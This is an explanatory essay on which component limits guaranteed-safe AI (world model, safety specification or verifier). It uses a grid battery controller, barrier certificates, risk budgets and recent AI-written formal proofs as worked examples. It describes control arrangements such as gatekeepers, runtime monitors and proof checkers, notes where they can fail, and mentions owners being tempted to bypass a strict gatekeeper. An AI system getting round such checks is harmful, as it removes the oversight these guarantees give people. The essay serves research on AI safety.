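# Which component is the bottleneck for guaranteed-safe AI

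## The three components and two meanings of bottleneck

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which a powerful AI system's output takes effect only if mathematical evidence shows that its consequences will be acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defined the family and identified its three shared components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces and checks evidence that an output meets the specification relative to the world model. This evidence usually includes a number, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

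The proposal responds to a weakness of testing. Developers mostly judge an AI system by trying it on many inputs and asking skilled people to provoke bad behaviour, but passing these tests does not show what the system would do on inputs nobody tried. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers developed a deeper theory.

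They acknowledge that the same move will be hard for AI, and describe accurate world models, precise specifications and formal verification at scale as difficult problems. Supporters and critics disagree about which of these problems holds back the rest, partly because "bottleneck" can mean either the component that requires the most labour or the one that leaves the most risk.

### A battery controller, step by step

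Supporters often cite electricity grids as an example. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, proposed using AI to decide when storage should charge and discharge. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project on using machine learning to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, the lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting such methods.

Suppose an AI controls large batteries in Great Britain and sends them a new order every second. The grid's frequency stays near 50 hertz while generation matches demand, and falls when demand is greater. If a power station fails, discharging the batteries promptly slows the fall, while ordering them to charge at that moment would speed it up.

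Part of the world model for this controller already exists. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, simulates how frequency changes after a fault, based on demand, the grid's inertia, credible faults, the small generators that disconnect as a result, and the delivery of fast backup power. Inertia is the energy stored in heavy spinning machines, which resists changes in frequency. The core physics is a short formula, in which the initial rate of fall equals 50 times the lost power divided by twice the stored energy. With 120 gigawatt-seconds stored, losing one gigawatt makes frequency fall by about 0.21 hertz per second, so it would drop from 50 to 49.2 hertz in roughly four seconds if nothing responded. A full model for the controller would add the batteries' charge levels, their ratings and the delay before an order arrives.

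It would also need demand, which depends on what millions of people do. Nobody can predict each of them, but the model can allow total demand to take any value within a wide band and to change at any rate up to some limit. A model that allows more behaviours than the real system has is an *over-approximation*. A guarantee that covers every behaviour the model allows also covers whatever people actually do, as long as demand stays within those limits. A world model is *sound* if it allows everything the real system can do. Formally, if the world moves one step from any real state, the result, described in the model's vocabulary, must be among the successors that the model permits. Widening the band makes the model more likely to be sound but makes a useful guarantee harder to get, and much of the dispute about modelling is over whether a workable width exists outside engineered systems.

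The grid again provides a real example, this time of a specification. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026), in which Britain's energy regulator approved NESO's policy, contains a limit in the form a specification needs: after the sudden loss of a single large source or user of power, frequency should stay between 49.2 and 50.5 hertz. The policy does not require the same protection against all simultaneous losses, because NESO judged that the extra backup would cost too much for the protection it added. Somebody has to make such choices before any proof can start. Dalrymple's 2025 article adds limits on voltage and a minimum number of minutes of backup power.

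A specification can also refer directly to harm. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives a sample specification that requires the probability of the AI harming someone to be below one in 10,000. In this sample, the AI harms a person if that person comes to harm with the AI in control and would not have if the AI had done nothing. The formula is brief because it leaves harm itself to be defined elsewhere.

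The verifier does two jobs, which the parties to the dispute treat very differently. One is *proof search*, which means finding a *certificate*, a mathematical object that lets a machine confirm that the controller meets the specification. One common kind, the barrier certificate, is a function B over the states of the world model. B is zero or less wherever the controller may start and above zero at every unsafe state, and the model allows no step from a state where B is zero or less to one where it is above zero. B therefore stays at zero or less after every step, so the system never becomes unsafe.

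A probabilistic version of this function puts an upper limit on the chance of reaching an unsafe state. This version, R, is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and has an expected value that never rises from one step to the next, whichever of its permitted behaviours the model follows. If R starts at one in a million, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most one in a million.

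Finding B or R for a neural network that controls a grid may be very hard, but the finder need not be trustworthy, because a bad candidate fails the check. Dalrymple therefore has a powerful AI search for the certificate and a *proof checker*, a small trusted program, accept or reject it. A checker is sound if it accepts only valid certificates. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the search to finding a needle in a haystack and the check to confirming that it is a needle, and they note that a few hundred lines of code are enough for the check.

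That comparison makes some certificates look easier to check than they are. When B is a neural network, someone must show that its conditions hold across a continuous range of states, and *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) reports that this often takes too much computation for complex control tasks. It proposes verifying only the states that the system could reach in the near future, and doing so repeatedly during operation. Verifying these conditions is part of proof search, because a checker can stay small only if the argument it receives is already complete.

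The *gatekeeper* is a trusted system between the AI and the batteries that lets an output take effect only if its certificate passes verification. Dalrymple describes two arrangements. In the main one, engineers certify the whole controller before they deploy it. In the other, each order needs a certificate showing that, after the batteries carry it out, a simple backup controller could very probably still steer the grid to safety. If a certificate fails or arrives late, the gatekeeper hands control to the backup, and the previous order's certificate has already shown that the backup can very probably cope. A *runtime monitor* also compares observations with the world model during operation and hands control to the backup when they disagree.

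*TwinGridShield* (2026) describes a prototype close to the second arrangement. A deterministic model of the network and a checker of fixed limits determine whether a proposed command reaches the grid's controls. No unsafe command reached them in the tests, but a configured random source stood in for the language model that would propose commands. The paper leaves voltage limits to future work, and the formal rule protects the grid only if the network model and the measurements are accurate.

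Dalrymple and colleagues formally define the system as a tuple (π, m, ψ, V). The policy π maps a history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. The world model m maps a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over what comes next, rather than the single distribution an ordinary simulator would return, which leaves room for over-approximation. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or bounds that value. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a range that people have agreed to permit.

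### How strong each component can be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade approaches to building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. For world models, the scale runs from 0 to 5. Level 0 has no model, and Level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator. Level 2 uses a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature. At Level 3, experts have fully audited the causal models. Level 4 requires formal verification that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5 needs no model because the specification must hold in every possible world. A rule that the controller never orders a battery to exceed its rated power could reach Level 5 because it concerns only the controller's own outputs, but a rule about the grid's frequency could not.

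The difficulties they describe are greater in settings further from engineering. People can write adequate models by hand where the setting is known or controllable, as for aircraft controllers, but perhaps not for human users, economies or ecosystems. Models learned from data tend to be confidently wrong in new situations, and deriving a model from physics would take immense computation. They doubt that anyone can model human behaviour in a way that is both interpretable and highly accurate, so they instead allow a set of behaviours for each person. They answer the objection that the world is too complex by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair answer to a critic who prefers another method, but the assumptions could still be false.

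The specification scale has eight levels. Level 0 is no specification, Level 1 relies on the intuitions of human judges, and Level 2 uses natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets. Level 3 is a hand-written formal statement of some limited property, such as the frequency band. Level 4 uses logic at the top but relies on neural networks to connect words such as "injury" to physical states. At Level 5, AI writes the parts of the specification and people audit all of them. Level 6 is a comprehensive specification written by hand, and Level 7 would encode everything that humans might want in every context.

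Controller designers routinely write specifications like the frequency band. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, where harm depends on countless facts about the listener and people disagree about the edge cases. A measurable stand-in for harm may stop tracking actual harm once an AI optimises against it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Learning the specification from human behaviour does not solve the problem either, because several different sets of preferences can fit even unlimited data. A point in favour of Dalrymple and colleagues is that safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, one can define a collision without defining correct object recognition.

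The scale for verifiers goes up to 10. Levels 1 to 3 cover increasingly systematic testing, and Levels 4 and 5 cover automated searches for inputs that cause failure. Methods at Levels 6 and 7 would cover every input if they ran forever. Level 8 adds a bound on what remains uncovered after a finite time, Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. Strong guarantees need at least Level 8. Level 9 is enough for formal proofs, since people have to understand only the proof checker. As of 2024, verifying even simple properties of software was difficult because it took highly specialised labour.

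A verifier can also bound the rate of unsafe actions without proving each action safe. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) presents a method that limits, with high confidence, how often a black-box controller's actions would leave grid equipment open to overload if any one component failed. An operator would have to decide whether a small known rate of such actions is tolerable, which is a question about the specification.

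### The bottleneck as cost

The *cost bottleneck* is the component that takes most of the time and labour needed to produce a guarantee. In a hypothetical project of 100 working days, proof search takes 80 days, the world model 10, the specification 7 and the checker 3. If AI made proof search 100 times faster, those 80 days would shrink to 0.8. The other work would still take 20 days, so the project would take 20.8 days and be about 4.8 times faster overall.

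The general rule is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If a step takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. With p at 0.8, even instant proofs would make the whole only five times faster. Relieving a cost bottleneck also moves it to another step. Modelling, a tenth of the original work, is now 10 days out of 20.8, or about 48%. If modelling then became ten times faster as well, the project would take 11.8 days, and the specification would account for 7 of them.

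The overall gain depends heavily on how much of the original effort went to proof search. If that had been only half, the same hundredfold improvement would have made the whole process slightly less than twice as fast.

The steps also depend on one another, which Amdahl's law does not account for. A failed proof often exposes a mistake in the model or the specification, so faster proving can shorten the work on both. If proofs took less effort, engineers might also be able to choose a wider, more cautious world model that they previously could not prove anything about. Either effect would make better proof search more useful than the simple calculation implies.

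### The bottleneck as remaining risk

The *assurance bottleneck* is the component that contributes most of the risk that remains after a guarantee is produced. Finding it requires examining the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved.

Let ε be the certificate's upper bound on the chance, under the world model, of violating the specification during one day of operation. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, Ben Goldhaber, a co-author of the 2024 paper, mentioned one in a million as an example for power infrastructure. If the battery controller does cause harm, the grid may have done something that the world model does not allow, the specification may have failed to exclude that kind of harm, the checker may have accepted an invalid certificate, or the running controller may have differed from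 the certified one. If none of these happened, the grid behaved in a way that a valid certificate covers and the harm violated the specification, and the chance of that is at most ε.

The probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound, and it gives:

P(harm) ≤ ε + p(model unsound) + p(specification misses the harm) + p(checker wrong or system mismatched)

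With illustrative values of 10⁻⁶ for ε, 10⁻² for the model, 10⁻³ for the specification and 10⁻⁵ for the checker and the match together, the sum is 0.011011, or about 1.1%. Tightening the proof a thousandfold, to an ε of 10⁻⁹, lowers the sum to 0.011010001, a reduction of less than one part in 10,000. Halving the chance that the model is unsound instead lowers it to 0.006011. The world model contributes about 91% of the total in this budget, so it is the assurance bottleneck, although it took only a tenth of the labour in the cost example.

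The bottleneck depends on the inputs, so swapping the figures for the model and the specification would make the specification the bottleneck. The sum is also an upper bound rather than a forecast, because a grid can depart from its model without hurting anyone. This gives a runtime monitor a chance to switch to the backup before harm occurs. If the monitor caught nine in ten departures and switched in time, the model's contribution would fall to 10⁻³, equal to the specification's, and the total would fall to about 0.2%.

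The guarantee also weakens over time. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if a model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a policy proven safe relative to it stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If a controller acts every second and δ is one in ten million, again an illustrative figure, the bound is 99.1% for a day. That leaves at most about a 0.9% chance of failure, close to the one-in-a-hundred model error assumed above. For a year the bound is about 4%, which is hardly a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a system for a limited period and requiring fresh verification before it continues.

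People have to estimate the unproved terms, and Britain's grid is one example of how that can go. NESO calculated that an extra 200 megawatts of fast backup power would cut the risk of frequency falling below 49.2 hertz from once in 7.3 years to once in 23 years. Ofgem refused the plan in December 2025. Keith Bell, the professor Ofgem had commissioned to review the method, found the factors mostly reasonable but the evidence too unclear to give others confidence in the level of risk. Ofgem asked NESO for better evidence that it had validated the simulations and a more open account of how it had estimated the probabilities, then approved the plan in May 2026. Ofgem objected largely to the presentation, and the main recommendations survived. Still, a lack of confidence in the model delayed approval for months, even though engineers understand the grid well.

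It can be hard to tell a bad model from a bad specification. In findings published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, an expert panel traced the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal to several interacting factors that produced fast rises in voltage and a cascade of generator disconnections. A specification that mentioned only frequency would not have excluded the voltage rises. It would have excluded the collapse that followed, but a certificate could still have passed if the world model did not include high voltage leading to the loss of generators. A rule that voltage must never drop below some level, which Dalrymple's article uses only as an illustration, looks sensible but would also have missed the voltage rises.

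### Four views

Some opposing claims about the bottleneck are compatible because they use the word in different senses. For the same battery controller, proof search can take most of the labour while the world model leaves most of the risk.

On the first view, the constraint is finding proofs. Formal guarantees are rare because certificates have required so much expert labour, and AI that can search for them with little labour will bring guarantees within reach of far more systems. On the second view, the constraint is modelling, because no available model of an *open environment*, a setting whose relevant behaviours nobody can list or bound in advance, is both sound and precise enough to be useful. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research directions, likewise describes verifiable world models as still hard to construct. On the third view,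 the constraint is the specification, because a system can have a perfect proof that it meets an incomplete specification and still do whatever the specification failed to rule out. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 revision of ARIA's plan, expects trust to concentrate in specifications and their surrounding assumptions as proof search scales up. On the fourth view, the constraint is the checker and its connection to the running system, since an error in the checker, its axioms or the hardware beneath it can void every certificate at once.

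## The view that finding proofs is the constraint and AI will lift it

Mathematical proofs are often hard to find but easy to check. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) based their plan for controlling highly capable AI on this difference. They want powerful computers to run only *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a formal specification. Very little such software exists, which they attribute largely to the effort of writing the code and its proof.

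Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering a useful algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. Machine learning already outperforms people at discovering algorithms for tasks such as translation. They want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to notice omissions. They regard writing the code and proving it correct as the really hard work, and they want AI to take it over.

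Proponents of this view are optimistic because proof search resembles other problems AI has mastered, such as Go. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed, but checking each candidate is quick. The checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. AI can also shorten the search by splitting a goal into smaller ones. If finding a proof of length n takes 2ⁿ steps, finding one of length 2n takes 2²ⁿ, but finding two separate halves takes 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. When n is 20, splitting the proof reduces the search from about a trillion steps to about two million.

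The saving depends on guessing a good halfway point in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro think language models can often do this for software, because good programmers already have an informal argument for why their code works and usually build it from small parts. An AI would have to recover that argument and make it rigorous.

As in Dalrymple's plan, nobody has to trust the AI that searches for proofs, because it never writes the proof checker. Failure to find a good enough proof is also fairly harmless. Suppose the true chance that a battery controller causes a blackout is one in a million, but the best bound that proof search can find is 30%. The gatekeeper rejects the controller, and the grid loses the benefit of better batteries but stays as safe as before. An error in the world model or the specification is worse, because the gatekeeper could then approve a dangerous controller. The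 main risk from weak proof search is that the gatekeeper will reject nearly everything and its owners may be tempted to bypass it.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proofs are necessary. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated in some way that a powerful AI may find. This does not show that a usable proof exists. A program with only 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states. Checking each of them would settle whether the program is safe, but no computer could finish. Model checkers, which are programs that systematically explore a system's states, constantly run into this problem. They need good heuristics to avoid most of the work, and proponents hope AI will supply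 them.

### What the seL4 proof cost

seL4 is the standard example of how much work proofs used to take. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, of which the group verified 7,500. The proof was 200,000 lines long, all written by hand, and the whole project took about 25 person-years.

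According to the breakdown seL4's developers published in 2009, designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years and the proof took about 20. Of those 20, 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 into seL4 itself. The most abstract specification took about four person-months. Leaving out the reusable tools, the project would have taken about a fifth of the effort if the proof had required none, which is close to the hypothetical project in which proof search took 80 of 100 days. The developers expected a similar kernel to need only 6 person-years of proof the next time, but that is still well over twice the effort of writing the kernel.

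Most of the difficulty was in finding *invariants*, properties that hold at the start and that every operation preserves. A simple one is that no two objects in the kernel's memory overlap. The team proved more than 150 of these. The proof had two stages. The first connected the abstract specification to a more detailed one, and the second connected the detailed specification to the C code. Invariants accounted for about 80% of the effort in the first stage, which took almost three times as much work as the second.

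Proving also improved the specification. The first stage led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the detailed one, and about half of these fixed bugs in the design or its algorithms. The second stage exposed 144 defects in the C code, after 16 had already been found through ordinary use and another development project. The 11 person-years therefore included much debugging as well as proof search, and a project that gets its proofs from AI will still need people to decide what to do about the mistakes the proofs expose.

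Earlier automation had not removed the labour of proof. Lean (2026), a presentation by the developers of the Lean proof assistant, reports that the automated solver Z3 caught thousands of defects at Microsoft. But its proofs for whole programs were too brittle, because a minor edit to the code could break them. Leonardo de Moura, who had created Z3, started Lean in 2013 to combine such automation with proofs that people guide.

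### How much proving AI could do by autumn 2026

Proof search improved greatly in the three years after Tegmark and Omohundro wrote. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote it in 11 days, working largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean. OpenAI took 17 hours to verify in Lean its 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Cook estimated in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would have needed 132,800 hours. That figure is very rough because it assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of an undergraduate textbook, but even if it were ten times too high, people would have needed about 13,000 hours.

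The Fermat proof also showed that AI can produce proofs faster than people can absorb them. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that none of the proof's 13 million lines can currently enter Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Mathlib does not accept AI reviews, and human reviewers already have hundreds of submissions waiting. This is a smaller problem for guaranteed-safe AI. Mathematicians want a library that people can read and extend, whereas the user of a certificate must understand what it establishes but can leave the proof to the checker.

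Software is closer to what the plan needs, and here too AI had begun to replace expert labour. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) described *vericoding*, his name for having AI write code together with a proof of its correctness. He reported success rates of 82% in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. For the easier task of verifying programs automatically, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

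Larger projects followed in 2026. Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification, used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook on the foundations of programming from the proof assistant Rocq into Lean, with a proof that the translation was faithful. This took about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Claude finished a 7,800-line correctness proof for part of a compiler in about 96 hours with little human involvement. Its author had earlier spent several months on a comparable proof by hand. This comparison is more useful than most because the same person knew the work involved in both proofs.

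### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem published the largest test so far of the claim that AI can lift the constraint on software proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* starts from the same diagnosis as Tegmark and Omohundro, that verification could show that code is free of bugs but took years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most projects. The researchers had Claude prove security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries.

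The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs *fuzz tests* on open-source software. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and reports any that make it crash. Each test calls the library through a particular function, its entry point. Fuzzing finds many bugs, but it tries only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since the number of inputs of up to 64 megabytes has about 154 million digits.

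OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes how an Anthropic project automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs covered 239 entry points and established that the program exits normally, without a crash or a memory-safety error.

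A proof can cover so many inputs because the same argument applies to all of them. Suppose a program reads its input in a loop and copies each byte into a block of memory. A proof might establish that the position for the next byte is inside the block at the start, and that if it is inside before one pass through the loop, it is inside before the next. This invariant rules out writing past the end of the block, whatever the bytes are. Real libraries need a great many such arguments that fit together.

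Claude proved the properties for compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs, rather than for the source code that programmers write. Compilers sometimes contain bugs, and a proof about the compiled program holds even if the compiler made a mistake, so the compiler is not part of the trusted base. This makes the proof much longer. OpenNET puts the total at about 180 million lines for Rocq, which is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. One program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction.

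Measuring proofs by length overstates the progress, though. The seL4 proof shows that the C code does what a full specification of the kernel requires, while most of the new proofs show only that a library does not fail in certain ways. That could be true even of a library that returned a wrong answer to every request. In one case, Claude also worked on a stronger property, proving that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format.

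The attempts at proof also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the memory set aside for them. These discoveries are good evidence that the proofs cover more than the tests did. They also show that software has an advantage over much of the physical world, because someone could change the program and try again when a desired theorem turned out to be false.

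The guarantees apply only to the chosen entry points, to inputs below the size limit, and to a mathematical model of a Linux machine with a RISC-V processor, a relatively simple design. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes the study's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with glibc, a different version of the standard C library from the one Claude verified. A proof about one compiled program does not automatically transfer to another, even when both come from the same source code.

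Other groups reached these more common processors within three weeks. Leip describes how the security companies Zellic and V12 used AI with expert guidance to build a model of x86 programs running under Linux. They started in mid-September and on 30 October published a proof covering a complete run of a small program that uses glibc. The code was considerably harder to verify than the RISC-V code. Even a short text-comparison routine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version they had to verify, against 14 and 4 in the simpler library on RISC-V. Their theorem assumes a specific processor and no interference from outside the program. It still holds if the program crashes during start-up, before its main part begins.

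In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of libsignal, the reference software for the encrypted messaging protocol Signal, on ARM processors. These properties go far beyond not crashing and include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. A human-guided AI agent wrote the specifications, and other agents searched for proofs on their own. Lean's checker accepted a proof only if it established the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people do have to trust, or about one line for every 250 lines of proof.

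This is the division of labour that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, applied to software that people use. It is strong evidence that proof search was the cost bottleneck for this kind of verification and that AI has largely relieved it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report the same change in *The proof is in the spec*. They write that their company, Runtime Verification, now attempts projects that were out of reach a few years ago, although they think the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling.

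Even if AI makes proofs easier to produce, verification may not become common, because proof labour is not the only obstacle. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists two others. Some languages, such as COBOL, which banks and governments still use, lack both a precise mathematical definition of what their programs do and the tools to reason about them. Organisations may also decline to adopt verified code even when it exists. AI may help with the missing definitions, as it did for x86. It helps much less with adoption, although proving that existing libraries are safe avoids the need to switch to new ones.

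### Certificates for physical systems

A software library is a poor proxy for an electricity grid. The library's state changes in discrete steps, and an engineer can say precisely what each instruction does, whereas a grid changes continuously and responds to weather, faults and millions of customers. Even with a sound world model of the grid, someone would have to find a rather different kind of certificate.

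The logic is still similar, because a barrier certificate is also an invariant. The main difference is that the states form a continuous space, so an engineer usually writes the invariant as a function of, for example, the frequency and the batteries' charge levels, rather than as a statement about objects in memory.

Random disturbances require the probabilistic version, R, which mathematicians call a *supermartingale*. The probability that the system becomes unsafe within N steps is at most R's starting value, R₀. To see why, suppose each run stops when the system becomes unsafe or after N steps, whichever comes first. R is at least 1 in every run that ends unsafely and at least 0 in every other run, so its expected final value is at least the probability of an unsafe ending. That expected value is also at most R₀, because no step raises R on average.

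A bound that holds however long the system runs is often too much to ask. If random disturbances continue for ever and can occasionally be very large, the grid will eventually leave any fixed band, and no certificate can show otherwise. Engineers can instead settle for a limited period. They look for a function V that is never negative, is at least M at every unsafe state, and has an expected value that rises by no more than c at each step. The same reasoning then gives:

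P(unsafe within N steps) ≤ (V₀ + cN) / M

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of V. Let x be the grid's deviation from 50 hertz, starting at zero. Each second the controller removes a tenth of the deviation, and then a random disturbance changes x by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 hertz. For simplicity, a deviation of 0.8 hertz or more in either direction counts as unsafe.

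The obvious candidate is V = x². Its expected next value is 0.81x² + 0.0025, so V rises by at most 0.0025 a second on average. V is at least 0.64 at every unsafe state, so the bound over N seconds is 0.0025N / 0.64. This reaches 1 after 256 seconds, so the certificate is uninformative beyond about four minutes.

Another certificate, V = exp(30x²), grows much faster as the deviation increases. It starts at 1, its expected value rises by less than 0.1 per second, and it is at least e^19.2, or about 218 million, at every unsafe state. Over an hour the bound is at most (1 + 360) / 218 million, or about 1.7 in a million. Changing only the certificate, with the same controller, world model and specification, has turned a useless bound into an informative one. For a grid with many variables the right function is much less obvious, so a better search could greatly improve the bound.

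### Neural controllers and the limits of transfer

The calculation was easy because the controller followed a one-line rule. If a neural network decides how the batteries respond, its output may depend on thousands of simple operations, and nobody can work out the expected change in V by hand. A common approach is to train another network as the certificate. A program then searches for states where that network breaks one of the required conditions, adds them to the training data and retrains the network. This repeats until the program shows that no such state remains.

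Showing this takes the most computation. The most direct method divides the range of possible states into small cells, tests each condition at the centre of every cell, and uses a limit on how quickly the functions can change to extend the result to the rest of the cell. With 100 divisions for each variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells, one with four has 100 million, and one with ten has 10²⁰. At a billion cells a second, checking the ten-variable system would take about 3,000 years, and a grid with hundreds of batteries has far more than ten variables. More sophisticated methods calculate limits on a network's output across a large cell and split the cell only where necessary. They can handle larger systems, but in the worst case the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

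Verifying neural certificates while the controller runs makes the calculation manageable, but operators have no complete guarantee before they switch the controller on.

Better theorem proving could help here by avoiding cells. An AI that recognises a useful structure in the equations might find a formula like exp(30x²). It might also show that a large grid consists of regions that influence one another only slightly, then certify each region separately, much as a long proof can be split into short ones. Skill at finding invariants for compiled code and intermediate theorems in mathematics is relevant to this work, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check the resulting argument about real numbers and probabilities just as it checks one about memory.

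But an AI can only use structure that exists. Tegmark and Omohundro expect proofs about code to be findable because programmers had reasons for thinking it would work. The recent successes also built on human reasoning. Andrew Wiles had published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and people designed the libraries not to crash. The analogy with software is weakest for neural controllers, because training produces no comparable argument. A controller may behave well in every test without anyone knowing why, and there may be no short explanation for an AI to formalise.

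The desired theorem may also be false. An over-approximation of demand includes some changes that will never happen, and a controller that is safe in practice may fail on one of them. Proof search cannot then produce a certificate. Engineers could alter the controller, add batteries or narrow the range of demand that the model allows. Narrowing the range is safe only if they have good evidence that demand will stay within it, and a theorem prover cannot provide that evidence.

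Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful systems carrying proofs will not be neural networks, because the inner workings of systems such as language models look too messy to verify. They would use neural networks to discover useful knowledge and then turn that knowledge into ordinary code, either by having AI write the code directly or through *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a trained network computes its answers. They also say that researchers still have to develop methods for proving limits on the probability of a bad outcome. Their argument therefore requires that the conversion into code succeed, but not that large neural controllers be certified as they stand.

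That condition is demanding for general AI systems. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need human-level general ability before it can express all its knowledge as code, and that by then it may be too late for the method to protect anyone. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark conjectured more hopefully that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows as networks become more intelligent. The success with existing software does not test this conjecture, because programmers had already written the code.

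The condition is much easier to meet for the battery controller. Engineers could ask an AI to write a conventional control program and its certificate from the start, then compare the program's performance with that of a neural network. If the program performs almost as well, recent progress in proving properties of code applies fairly directly, although the certificate still has to deal with continuous and random behaviour. If it performs much worse, the operator must either give up the better controller or wait for methods that can certify a neural network on a grid-sized system.

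## The view that modelling open environments is the constraint

Proof search, however good it becomes, cannot show that a real power grid will behave only in ways its world model allows. Some critics of guaranteed-safe AI think the plan fails here. They accept that engineers can model a processor, but doubt that anyone can model the settings where a powerful AI could do the most harm.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies mainly to two of these critics. Andrew Dickson published a long essay against the plan in 2024. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, raised related doubts in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

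### Dickson's three limitations

Dickson first argues that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, where safety matters. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool to check every reachable state of an onboard system's design for errors. This ruled out internal bugs, but not a short circuit, a defective transistor or a failure in the physical process of landing.

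About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. If verification had removed all of that risk, the failure rate would have dropped from about 50% to about 40%. These averages over many missions do not give the risk that Perseverance faced, but they show how a perfect proof about one component can leave most of the risk in place.

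Dickson adds that no manufacturer offers a proof that a car or a drone would never cause harm, even though such a proof would be worth a great deal of money. But proofs of any kind were very expensive until recently, so the absence of such safety proofs in 2024 could reflect the cost of proof search as well as the difficulty of modelling.

His second limitation is complexity. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone. The user might post the answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developer cannot even list the people whose minds the world model should include.

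The third limitation is missing data. Even with perfect physical laws, we can't predict anything without a starting state, and Dickson thinks measuring one is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same resolution would take up about 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that questions such as whether a molecule is toxic depend on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. They propose inferring those facts cautiously from observations. Dickson replies that the problem deserves more than a footnote, and expects AI's help with modelling to come too late.

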